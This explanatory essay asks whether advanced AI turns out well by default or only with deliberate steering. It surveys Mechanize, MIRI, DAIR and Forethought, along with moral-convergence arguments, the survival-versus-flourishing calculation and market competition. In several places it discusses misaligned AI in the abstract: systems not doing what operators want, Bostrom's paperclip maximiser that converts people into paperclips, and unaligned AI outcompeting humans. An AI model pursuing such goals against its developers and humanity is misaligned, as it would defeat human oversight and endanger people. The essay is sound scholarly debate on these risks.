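# Whether good outcomes from advanced technology are the default or must be actively secured

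## What "default" and "steering" mean in this dispute

People have long disagreed about whether new technology turns out well when nobody directs it. One side expects markets, science and ordinary adaptation to produce good results, as it thinks they mostly have so far. The other thinks a good future is unlikely unless people deliberately aim for one. The disagreement now centres on artificial intelligence (AI), and both sides frame it in terms of default outcomes and steering. The default outcome is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to change course. Steering is deliberate action to change which technologies people build, when they build them or how they use them.

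Three terms from AI research recur in this report. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as running programs or searching the web, rather than answering one question at a time. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Alignment means that an AI system has the aims its developers or users intend.

Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome, since an AI system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned. The looser everyday use of the word causes confusion. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10, where an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, by a researcher posting as MichaelA,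 lists five dangers that the phrase might cover, including AI that does not try to do what its operators want, AI that obeys the wrong operators, and AI that gives people what they believe they value but would reject on reflection. MichaelA could not tell which of the five Ord's estimate included.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: whether people can change the course of technology, whether that course would be good if nobody steered it, and whether anyone is fit to steer, given the harm that bad control can do. Answering one does not settle the others, though writers on all sides often argue as if it did.

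Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a captain steering a ship. They think physical constraints and economic incentives ensure that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone now chooses. This is technological determinism, the view that technology follows a largely fixed course. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they are delighted by the future they expect, with material abundance, medical cures and much longer lives. But their optimism needs a separate argument, because someone equally sure that the course is fixed could expect it to end in ruin.

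Their determinism is also milder than their title suggests. They concede that governments may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that anyone can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Delay and regulation are both steering as defined above, so by their account people keep some say over when they adopt such a technology and how they use it, but not over whether they adopt it.

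The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, holds the opposite combination of views, that people can change the course but that it ends badly if they don't. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a MIRI text with the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts the needs of marginalised communities first. It finds all three deterministic and calls MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic". That seems wrong about MIRI, which holds that superintelligence will very probably destroy humanity if development continues, but also that governments acting together could halt or strictly limit that development. MIRI is pessimistic about where the course leads if people don't change it, but its call for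 an off switch presupposes that they can.

Like MIRI and unlike Mechanize, Andreessen thinks people can change the course of technology. He spends so much of the manifesto attacking regulators because he thinks they could spoil a course that would otherwise go well. He therefore agrees with Mechanize, against MIRI, that people should not want to change it.

Two groups can agree that the unsteered course is bad and that people can change it, but disagree on the third question, who should steer. Each may regard the other's choice as part of the problem. As Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless people resist, and thinks resistance can work. It wants affected communities to direct research and to keep the right to refuse a harmful system outright, and does not conclude that governments or expert bodies should take charge. MIRI, by contrast,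 looks to centralised international control.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to explain in a 2024 lecture at Stanford why distrust of the default so often leads to a quarrel over who should steer. He reconstructs the outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear of misaligned AI. Choosing not to control something you care about means trusting whatever else will shape it, and on Yudkowsky's outlook there is very little to trust. In his view, nature is indifferent, greater intelligence does not bring better values, and competition favours power over goodness whenever the two conflict. So some agent with the right values must do the shaping, and nobody else's values match yours as closely as your own. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning gives people with different values the same grounds for fearing one another as for fearing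 AI. He presents the underlying intuition as hazy, "not at all an airtight argument", but it does show how quickly people can move from thinking that someone must steer to thinking that they must do it themselves.

Steerers may also be unfit because they are too slow, even if their intentions are good. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, September 2026) described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting" while incidents with AI agents multiplied. It quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had told the *New York Times* that "there are no adults in this room." A reader who accepts this account could believe that the default is bad and that better control is possible in principle, yet still oppose every actual proposal for it.

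### How much effort the default includes

"By default" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean no effort, where nobody tests, regulates or complains. It can mean ordinary effort, where regulators, product testing and public protest work about as they usually do. Or it can mean only that there is no extraordinary effort. The baseline then includes even specialists who work full time on the danger, and excludes only some further large programme.

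Few writers say which baseline they mean by "default", but AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* does. It summarises a common argument that superhuman AI would bring about something as bad as extinction, and it lists "inaction" among its assumptions, meaning that people take no further special action to reduce the risk. It makes this assumption because the argument should help people decide whether to act, not as a prediction that they won't. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, uses a different baseline. It asks how the future would go with no serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcomes overall. That baseline can still include a great deal of regulation and safety work with more modest aims.

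The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's forecasts show why it matters what counts as the default. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention from current longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future). That baseline leaves out only the longtermists' additional work and still includes everyone else's. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he still did not expect catastrophic misalignment by default, though he thinks the danger plausible enough to justify significant effort. Part of his reason was that researchers would see many of the problems in advance and act on them. By then he led the Google DeepMind team that works on preventing such misalignment. In 2019, when he was a doctoral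 student, safety research like his could be counted as special effort. Six years later a large company did such work routinely, so it had become part of the default.

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the later interview, introduced Shah as a dissenter. The prevailing view in AI safety, he wrote, is that "without a massive effort" the aims of AI systems will probably diverge disastrously from human aims. Shah does disagree with many people in the field, but some of the apparent distance between the two camps may arise because "without a massive effort" and "with the work that companies already do" are different conditions.

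An invented example makes the point with numbers. Suppose everyone accepts the following estimates.

| Effort (invented figures) | Chance of a good outcome | Who calls this "the default" |
|---|---|---|
| None at all | 60% | A pessimist who counts regulation and testing as steering |
| Ordinary | 80% | An optimist who expects regulators, testers and protesters to carry on as usual |
| Strong | 95% | Nobody |

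The optimist and the pessimist are both right, because they mean different things by "default". The optimist means ordinary effort, under which things will probably go well, with an 80% chance of success. The pessimist means the top row, where the chance of disaster is 40%. But the pessimist can also argue from ordinary effort, since its 20% chance of disaster is far higher than the risk people accept when they fly, and strong effort would cut it to 5%. Someone who takes "default" to mean everything short of extraordinary effort will put the chance of success between 80% and 95%. A forecaster who thinks strong and ordinary effort are equally likely will say 87.5%, which is a sound prediction but of little help to anyone deciding whether to make the strong effort.

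These people all agree about the world. If they really disagreed, they would give different figures. Steering would hardly be worth the effort if the three rows were 90%, 92% and 93%, but it would matter more than almost anything else if they were 5%, 10% and 60%. The value of steering depends on the gaps between the rows, which a single probability of doom or success doesn't show.

Ordinary effort also varies, which the table does not show. Regulators act and the public protests partly because someone has raised an alarm, so an optimist who relies on the second row relies partly on pessimists to keep warning.

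### Good by which standard

"Good", like "default", is used in different senses. The lowest standard in use is survival, meaning that humanity avoids extinction and does not permanently lose control of its future. A higher standard is broad prosperity, where people are rich, free, healthy and at peace. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an ambitious version of this, which they call common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion happy people who live more or less as they like, very little animal suffering, and no war.

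The highest standard is a near-best future, one that achieves most of the value that could have been achieved. Forethought defines the "best feasible" future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. The essay uses gambles to compare values. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the near-best future and early extinction would be better than having the other future for certain. So if a common-sense utopia is less than half as good as a near-best future, one should prefer the coin toss to it. Forethought admits that this does not seem intuitively obvious, but believes that a common-sense utopia could fall far short.

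So a person can be an optimist by the first standard and a pessimist by the third, as MacAskill is. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what it could. Using 80% and 10% as round numbers, removing every threat to survival would add a 20% chance of a future worth a tenth of the best feasible one, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% times the missing nine tenths, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. These inputs are one philosopher's guesses, and the ratio is very sensitive to them. At 99% and 1% it rises to 9,801. The ratio also leaves out how hard each gain is to achieve. MacAskill thinks that improving good futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophes, so he gives the two kinds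 of work roughly equal priority. His low figure for quality rests on the claim that few possible futures come close to the best and that people are unlikely to find one unaided.

The standards can overlap. Taken literally, "a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects" includes a rich and contented world stuck for ever at a tenth of its potential, so common-sense utopia could count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought avoids this by using the term only for futures worth close to nothing.

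Much of the argument about AI is between people who judge outcomes by different standards. Barnett and colleagues argue for prosperity, promising cures and abundance. Shah's 90% estimate concerned survival, and only one way humanity could fail to survive. MacAskill could accept both claims and still consider the default outcome poor.

### The main positions

Those who favour full speed, including Andreessen and Mechanize, argue that faster technology brings large benefits and that attempts to restrain it do harm or fail. *Technocalvinism* (2025), by Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago, replies directly to Mechanize. It rejects total determinism and defends differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

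A third camp relies on adaptation and resilience. Its founding text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They call for "dramatic institutional change" and for resilience to become central to the defences against AI risk, with alignment as only one part, so they are not defending the default. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, take the same approach to critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think organisations are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

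MIRI argues for slowing down and, in the strongest version of its position, for an international halt. Forethought wants people to aim for a much better future than survival or prosperity alone would bring, though it warns against committing to any blueprint. MacAskill's more immediate goal is what he calls viatopia, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be.

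## How small the target is, and whether anyone would find it unaided

The philosophical case for steering begins with a mistrust that Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", taking Yudkowsky as his example. Deep atheists reject God and also distrust other things that an ordinary atheist might trust, such as nature or the power of reason. In nature, for example, old elephants starve once their last set of teeth has gone. Yudkowsky rates intelligence very highly as a way of getting things done, but he thinks it gives no guidance about what is worth doing.

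This outlook rests partly on an argument about what to expect before looking at any evidence. If a good God had made the world, people could presume that things are good even where they seem not to be. Without one, a good state of affairs is one arrangement among a great many, and expecting it by default is like shaking a box of sand and expecting a sandcastle. Carlsmith admits that this argument is far from rigorous and that it depends on what one values, since shaken sand would satisfy someone who only wants there to be no suffering. Evidence can also quickly override the argument, as it does for cars, which are common even though hardly any possible arrangements of atoms are cars.

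Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, thinks that experiences such as a personal tragedy can push people towards this stance, and that it is often more an emotional disposition than a scientific belief. He also explores a contrasting stance, "optimistic cosmism", which values much about the universe that nobody had reason to expect. Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook. If that outlook depends so heavily on temperament, the case for steering needs a firmer premise. Yudkowsky's premise is that intelligence and good aims are independent.

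### Would a capable mind find out what is good?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this premise the orthogonality thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) quotes his claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with "more or less any final goal." Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence that aims to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth, including its people, into them. If such a system reasoned better, it would find more ways to make paperclips but would have no new reason to want something else.

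*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory builds in that separation by treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. The criticism may well be right about the AI systems people actually build. But the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and a pessimist needs only the weaker claim that greater intelligence does not reliably bring good aims. To rebut that claim, a critic would have to show that intelligence and good aims are strongly correlated in machines as well as in evolved animals.

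*SciFi-Benchmark* also reports that a language model, given the paperclip scenario, understood the ethics of the situation and what people intended, and counts this as evidence against the thesis. This is weak evidence, because the dispute is about whether capable AI will care about ethics. Hardly anyone doubts that it will understand ethics, and Carlsmith remarks that everyone agrees such systems will know what people mean by "goodness".

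A more serious reply comes from moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the hopeful case that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them, and an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to. This might not reassure designers, since the AI would depart from human values wherever those are mistaken.

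Whether moral realism helps depends on how moral facts could influence minds. Carlsmith considers the possibility that they have no influence on the natural world. In that case, humans are as badly placed to know them as a paperclip-maker is, and human intuitions would match them only by luck. Alternatively, reason might both reveal the facts and make the reasoner care about them. Then, once everyone is intelligent enough, aliens and AI systems should come to share our morality, or a better one, just as they would come to share our arithmetic. A third possibility is that reason reveals the facts without motivating anyone, as when people accept that they ought to give more to charity and then don't. For someone worried about AI, this is hardly different from Yudkowsky's view. So realism makes steering unnecessary only if reason both reveals moral facts and motivates whoever grasps them, which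 nobody has yet been able to check.

### How one mistake could lose most of the value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if people stay in charge of the future and are rich, free and well-meaning, they could miss most of what is possible. They start with the present, in which someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them living in misery on farms every year, an opponent of abortion sees over 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist sees extreme inequality. These people disagree about what the catastrophe is, but each thinks the world has squandered much of its potential, and many people haven't noticed.

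Greater wealth would not automatically fix such problems. Future societies may contain vast numbers of digital beings, minds that run on computers. If people own these beings as they own software, the beings may live much worse lives than they could have had. If they instead get full voting rights, they may soon control society by outnumbering humans, which would be a disaster if something particular to human values matters. Population size raises a similar problem. If the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a small and very happy society loses nearly all the value that a vast one could have had. But on theories that count only wellbeing above some threshold, a vast population of modestly happy people may be the failure. Moorhouse and MacAskill take no side on these questions, but argue that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

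To show how a single error could matter so much, they suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors. If there are five factors, each between 0 and 1, a future that scores 0.9 on all five has a value of 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the value falls to about 0.07.

In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that, or 0.24.

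The model illustrates fragility but gives no evidence for it, because the multiplication and the independence of the factors are both assumptions. The result depends heavily on independence. If one underlying thing, such as how wisely a society makes decisions, determined all five factors, they might always rise and fall together. The average factor would still be 0.5, but the average future would be worth one sixth, more than five times as much as before. Moorhouse himself has pointed out that correlation can raise the expected value without improving any single factor on average. An optimist could therefore accept the multiplication and still expect much better results, arguing that societies that get one hard question right tend to get others right too.

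### Easygoing and fussy views of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not depend on the toy model. They call a moral view easygoing if it rates a wide range of futures as close to the best feasible one, and fussy if it rates very few of them that highly. Forethought's rough test is whether the view would rate fewer than 1% of surviving futures as mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the main types of moral view and find nearly all of them fussy.

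The essay begins with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest idle would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even using every galaxy would not be enough, because some uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than others. The evidence for such large differences is thin. In one preliminary survey that the essay cites, more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But intensity is not the same as value, and a factor of two is far smaller than the differences the argument needs.

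Many people think instead that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point more of the same adds very little. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, it makes no practical difference. The universe is so large, and so likely to contain other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range each addition counts for almost as much as the last. The target is easier to hit only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low.

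Even then, it matters how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it adds up good things and bad things separately, with the same limit on each, and that a common-sense utopia around a single star gets more than halfway to the upper limit. By symmetry, one star system's worth of misery gets more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread across all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars, with only one given over to misery, would then achieve less than half of the possible value. Avoiding that much misery across so many stars would be almost impossible, even though the same low limits make it easy to achieve enough good.

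The exception is a view that subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the ceiling to the result. This view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has absurd consequences. If millions of galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the total would be zero, no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would turn the whole into a mostly-great future. MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) summarised the argument in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). In response, a commenter called OscarD proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, but said it would probably make near-term extinction look attractive, because nothing would limit how bad a bad future could be.

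Easygoing views have strange implications, but so do fussy ones. On a view with no ceiling on value, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. If strange implications count against a theory, they count against both kinds, and the survey leaves the choice between them more open than its conclusion suggests.

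Someone unsure which view is right could average the values the views assign, though Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method. In one of Forethought's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of two views with one. Equal confidence in all three gives an average of 0.53, which is enough to count as mostly great. Their objection is that the result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging in this way would have had to give the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary choices, which does seem absurd. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give that view more influence, but differ on whether to play safe or gamble on the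 best outcome. They call such comparisons "very thorny".

### Whether people would converge

A narrow target need not be a problem if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* therefore asks whether most people with power would arrive at the correct moral view and act on it. The motive Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind is wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor doesn't have this motive if they would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more.

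Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them doesn't show that people's values have nearly converged. Someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both build hospitals. They will disagree when technology can produce a life of undifferentiated bliss in which a person wants hardly anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that reflection leads people to different views, which is disputed, since arguments might instead lead people to agree, as they do in mathematics. It does show that agreement among people who have reflected very little is poor evidence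 of what more reflection would produce.

The record of moral progress is open to similar doubts. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies, and neither cause is guaranteed to persist once AI does most of the work. Many groups also won better treatment by protesting and organising, which isn't possible for chickens or for digital minds designed never to complain.

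Superintelligent advisers would help people correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but they would be much less help to people who don't want their aims questioned. Politicians, for example, already pick advisers who share their outlook. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

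Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument works whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct view is probably very unlike what people now want, so they may ignore it once they learn it, or prefer not to learn it. If there are none, it is hard to see why people with different starting points should end up with exactly the same moral view. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including a huge range that no human has had, and on what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

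*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further, denying both that moral disagreements come down to misunderstanding or too little time to think and that human moralities rest on a shared core. This supports the doubts about convergence, but it also challenges the idea of a single target. Without a common standard, one person might judge a future to be a tenth as good as the best possible one, while another judges it nine tenths as good. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, says that people who reject moral facts can read "the correct view" as whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. The argument then still works, but each reader has to work out separately how close a future comes to the best.

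These doubts are also a problem for Yudkowsky, who trusts human values but not an AI's. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith examines the claim that pursuing a slightly wrong goal to the extreme leads to a worthless future, a claim that isn't limited to machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeating one perfect experience, which is Yudkowsky's example of a future that has lost its value. They might come to agree with Yudkowsky after enough thought, but Carlsmith calls this an "undefended empirical hypothesis". He does not think that most humans would ruin the future, and he notes an objection by Katja Grace of AI Impacts that Yudkowsky's examples of small changes to human values are rather special cases.

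Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought argue that if shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same narrow target, only something about the world could, such as one moral view having much better arguments than its rivals. That would presumably lead AI systems to the same target too. They therefore think it more likely that nearly all kinds of minds converge, or that almost none do, than that humans converge and AI systems don't. This weakens the case for keeping humans in control mainly because they would eventually agree.

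### What trade could rescue

People who never agree can still make deals. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Some goals can also be combined in the same place, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom jointly create beings that have both. Forethought therefore finds it more realistic to hope that some people reach the correct view and trade for what they want than to hope that everyone reaches it.

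Trade works best when at least one side is easy to satisfy. It helps much less when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. A group that starts with a tenth of the galaxies will then end up with roughly a tenth of what it wanted. Similar values can reduce the gains from trade further. Two people who each want everyone to worship, but to worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

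Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them to extract concessions from someone who does. If suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness, a civilisation that uses 1% of its resources to carry out the worst such threats has negative total value, however well it uses the rest. Trade also needs several parties with something to exchange, so if a small group seizes all the power, most of the potential partners are gone. Competition between values might also settle the future without anyone choosing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if people can prevent destructive threats, trade could bring about a mostly-great future on most of the views they consider, but not on those where value keeps growing with resources.

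On Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, self-interest could produce a world much better than today's, but not one close to the best. An economist might object that nobody needs to aim at the best outcome, since the world has become far richer largely because people pursued their own interests, and very few of them were trying to make the whole world rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the example but doubt that it carries over. Exchange enriches those who take part in it, but it does nothing for a digital servant whose misery is useful to its owner, or for happy people whom nobody has a reason to bring into existence.

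### The survival and flourishing calculation

MacAskill compares survival with flourishing using a formula he developed with Philip Trammell, in which the expected value of the future is S × F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best feasible future. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Raising S to 1 would add 0.02 and raising F to 1 would add 0.72, which gives the earlier ratio of 36. Doing both would add 0.92, which is 0.18 more than the sum of the separate gains, because improving the future adds more expected value when survival is certain.

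The ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S). With survival fixed at 80%, it changes as follows.

| Achieved value if humanity survives (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

If surviving futures achieve half of the best feasible value (F = 50%), flourishing still offers a larger gain than survival, but only by a factor of 4. The gains are equal when F equals S, and survival matters more when F is higher than S. Someone who expects a good outcome by default, and so puts F at 90%, should work on preventing catastrophe.

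Survival may be worth even less if the worlds most at risk of catastrophe are also the ones that would achieve least. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and will achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survives. A badly run one has a 38% risk and will achieve 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and 10% of the value, as before. Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. There is a 95% chance that their world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth 1.9% of the best on average, about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed. MacAskill and Trammell admit that higher risk could instead go with a more valuable future. For example, if advanced AI takes less computation to produce than people think, the danger may be greater, but the future may also have more to offer.

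MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival. They also think it is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so these two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these figures would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. But MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests that they do not rely heavily on the figures.

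### How much weight the 10% can bear

That caution is warranted because the 10% is a judgement, and nobody has measured anything like it. MacAskill earlier put F below 1%. He raised it to close to 10% because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after studying them more closely. At 80% survival, these revisions alone lower the ratio from more than 396 to between 36 and 76.

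The score also depends heavily on which future is used for comparison. Measured against the best feasible future, a world without war, poverty or disease could score close to zero, although its people would be no less happy. If astronomers found that humanity could reach twice as many galaxies, the score of a civilisation that stayed at home might halve. A low F means that much more was possible, which is relevant to deciding what to work on, but life in that future could still be good, and people today need not regard it as a failure.

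Under MacAskill and Trammell's definition of survival, a future is a near-total loss if it is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one. On the view that value has no ceiling, a common-sense utopia is worth a ten-thousandth of the best feasible future in Forethought's example. So on that view, their definition would put a permanent common-sense utopia in the same category as extinction.

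We can judge the yardstick by the gambles that define it. MacAskill and finm imagine a choice between a common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They report that their intuition strongly favours the utopia, but conclude that it is mistaken. Others could reasonably trust the intuition and conclude that something is wrong with the theory. The whole case for a low F depends on rejecting the intuition, and no argument in these essays compels readers to do so.

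The researcher Carl Shulman accepts the yardstick but questions what follows from it. He replied to MacAskill that if the value of the future is a product of a great many fragile factors, fixing one or two of them still leaves nearly all the value lost. Most of what is at stake would then lie in worlds where better reasoning and bargaining lead society to the right answers, so that the outcome is not fragile. In those worlds the main task is to prevent a disruption, such as a lasting dictatorship. MacAskill answered that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that fixing one factor could also be decisive in a world that had got all the others right. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because MacAskill also thinks that worlds where broad convergence is possible deserve the most attention.

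The most serious gap is that the toy model cannot represent futures worse than nothing, because a product of factors between 0 and 1 is never negative. A civilisation that spread suffering across many star systems might well be worse than an empty universe. If just one factor could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average value of the future would be exactly zero. MacAskill and Trammell state that they assume F is positive, and they count the risk of vast suffering as part of F. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things deserve about four to ten times the weight of good ones. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

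Very different mixes of futures can therefore have the same 10% average. Suppose that nine in ten surviving futures are worth 0.2 and the tenth is worth −0.8. F is still 0.1, and making survival certain still adds 0.02. But raising the value of the terrible futures to zero would add 0.064, more than three times as much, without making any good future better. If the terrible futures were worth −2, F would be −0.02, and raising the chance of survival would make things worse on average.

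## Whether competition and institutions keep serving people

Many optimists would settle for less than a near-best future, as long as it is good for the people who live in it. They have a serious reason to expect such a future without special effort, because competition has often rewarded people for giving others what they want. For example, if frost destroys part of the world's coffee crop, the price rises, so some drinkers switch to tea and growers elsewhere sell more. None of them needs to know about the frost or care about the other people involved.

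### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

Economists have a precise version of this idea, called the first welfare theorem. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave it its modern form in the early 1950s. Under certain conditions, a market in which supply equals demand for everything is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods and work could benefit anybody without harming somebody else.

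To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would benefit Ann and harm nobody. At market prices, Ann's share must cost more than she can afford, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they bought, or they could have had something they liked better for the same money. So the new arrangement is worth more in total than the old one. But firms have already chosen the most profitable production plans at those prices, so the economy cannot produce anything worth more, and the better arrangement is impossible.

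The theorem depends on several assumptions. Everybody must take prices as given, which fails when a firm is large enough to set them. Buyers must know what they are buying, and people must always want a little more of something. There must also be a market for everything that affects anyone, so that prices include every cost and benefit. Economists call the costs and benefits that prices leave out externalities.

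A technology with large side effects violates this last assumption. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company would earn an extra $50 million by releasing an AI system now instead of testing it for another six months, and that the early release carries a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the gain, but the company weighs the gain only against costs it will have to pay itself. A law that holds it liable for accidents would help. But if the company is worth $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from an early release is $10 million, still less than the $50 million it would gain.

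The other assumptions also hold less well for AI. Few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, and their customers can't easily check what those systems will do. Some of the people with the most to lose from a catastrophe are not yet born, so they have no influence as customers. Safety rules, taxes and compulsory insurance can correct some of these problems, so an optimist who counts regulators as part of the default has a much better case than one who relies on prices alone.

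Even where every assumption holds, efficiency doesn't guarantee that most people benefit. An economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient, because helping anyone else would leave the owner worse off. When an audience member suggested to Carlsmith that markets make competitors serve people's preferences, he answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If future buyers are unconscious AI systems that seek staples and paperclips, they may trade with each other very efficiently without serving people.

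### Whether good values can compete

Pessimists about competition point out that it rewards whatever wins. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how beings that spend time on enjoyment might lose out to others that only work and reproduce, perhaps until no conscious beings are left. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the same trap in many settings. Whenever competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who give it up prosper and the rest must copy them or disappear. Alexander calls this process Moloch, after the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrificed their children.

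Carlsmith separated several versions of the worry in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. One is that machines will outcompete human workers. He thinks this will eventually happen in almost every kind of work, and that only severe limits on competition could prevent it. But human values could still direct the work that AI systems do, much as a parent can hire a guard for the children without being good at fighting.

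That would require aligned AI, which may cost more to build than unaligned AI. People in the field call the extra cost an alignment tax. Carlsmith supposes that research has removed it and asks what could still go wrong.

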